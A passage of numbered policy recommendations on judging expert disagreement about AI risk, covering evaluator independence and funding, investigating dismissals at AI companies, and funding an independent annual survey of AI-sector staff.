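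5. Separate what can be measured now, such as the speed of AI research, from the probability of a catastrophe. Experts who disagree about the second may agree about the first, and that agreement may be enough to decide on a policy.
6. Ask evaluators who chose them, who paid, whether the company could veto or redact the report, and which conclusions depend on evidence that readers cannot see. Legislators can go further and require companies to show them that evidence in confidence.
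7. Treat a dismissal or resignation as a reason to investigate. Ask both sides for documents, and ask the people who stayed, with a promise of anonymity, whether they share the concern.
8. Pay for the survey that is missing. An independent body could put the same questions anonymously to staff at AI companies, evaluators, universities and campaign groups, repeat them every year, and follow people who change jobs. That would show how far the organisations differ and how much of the difference was there before anyone was hired.
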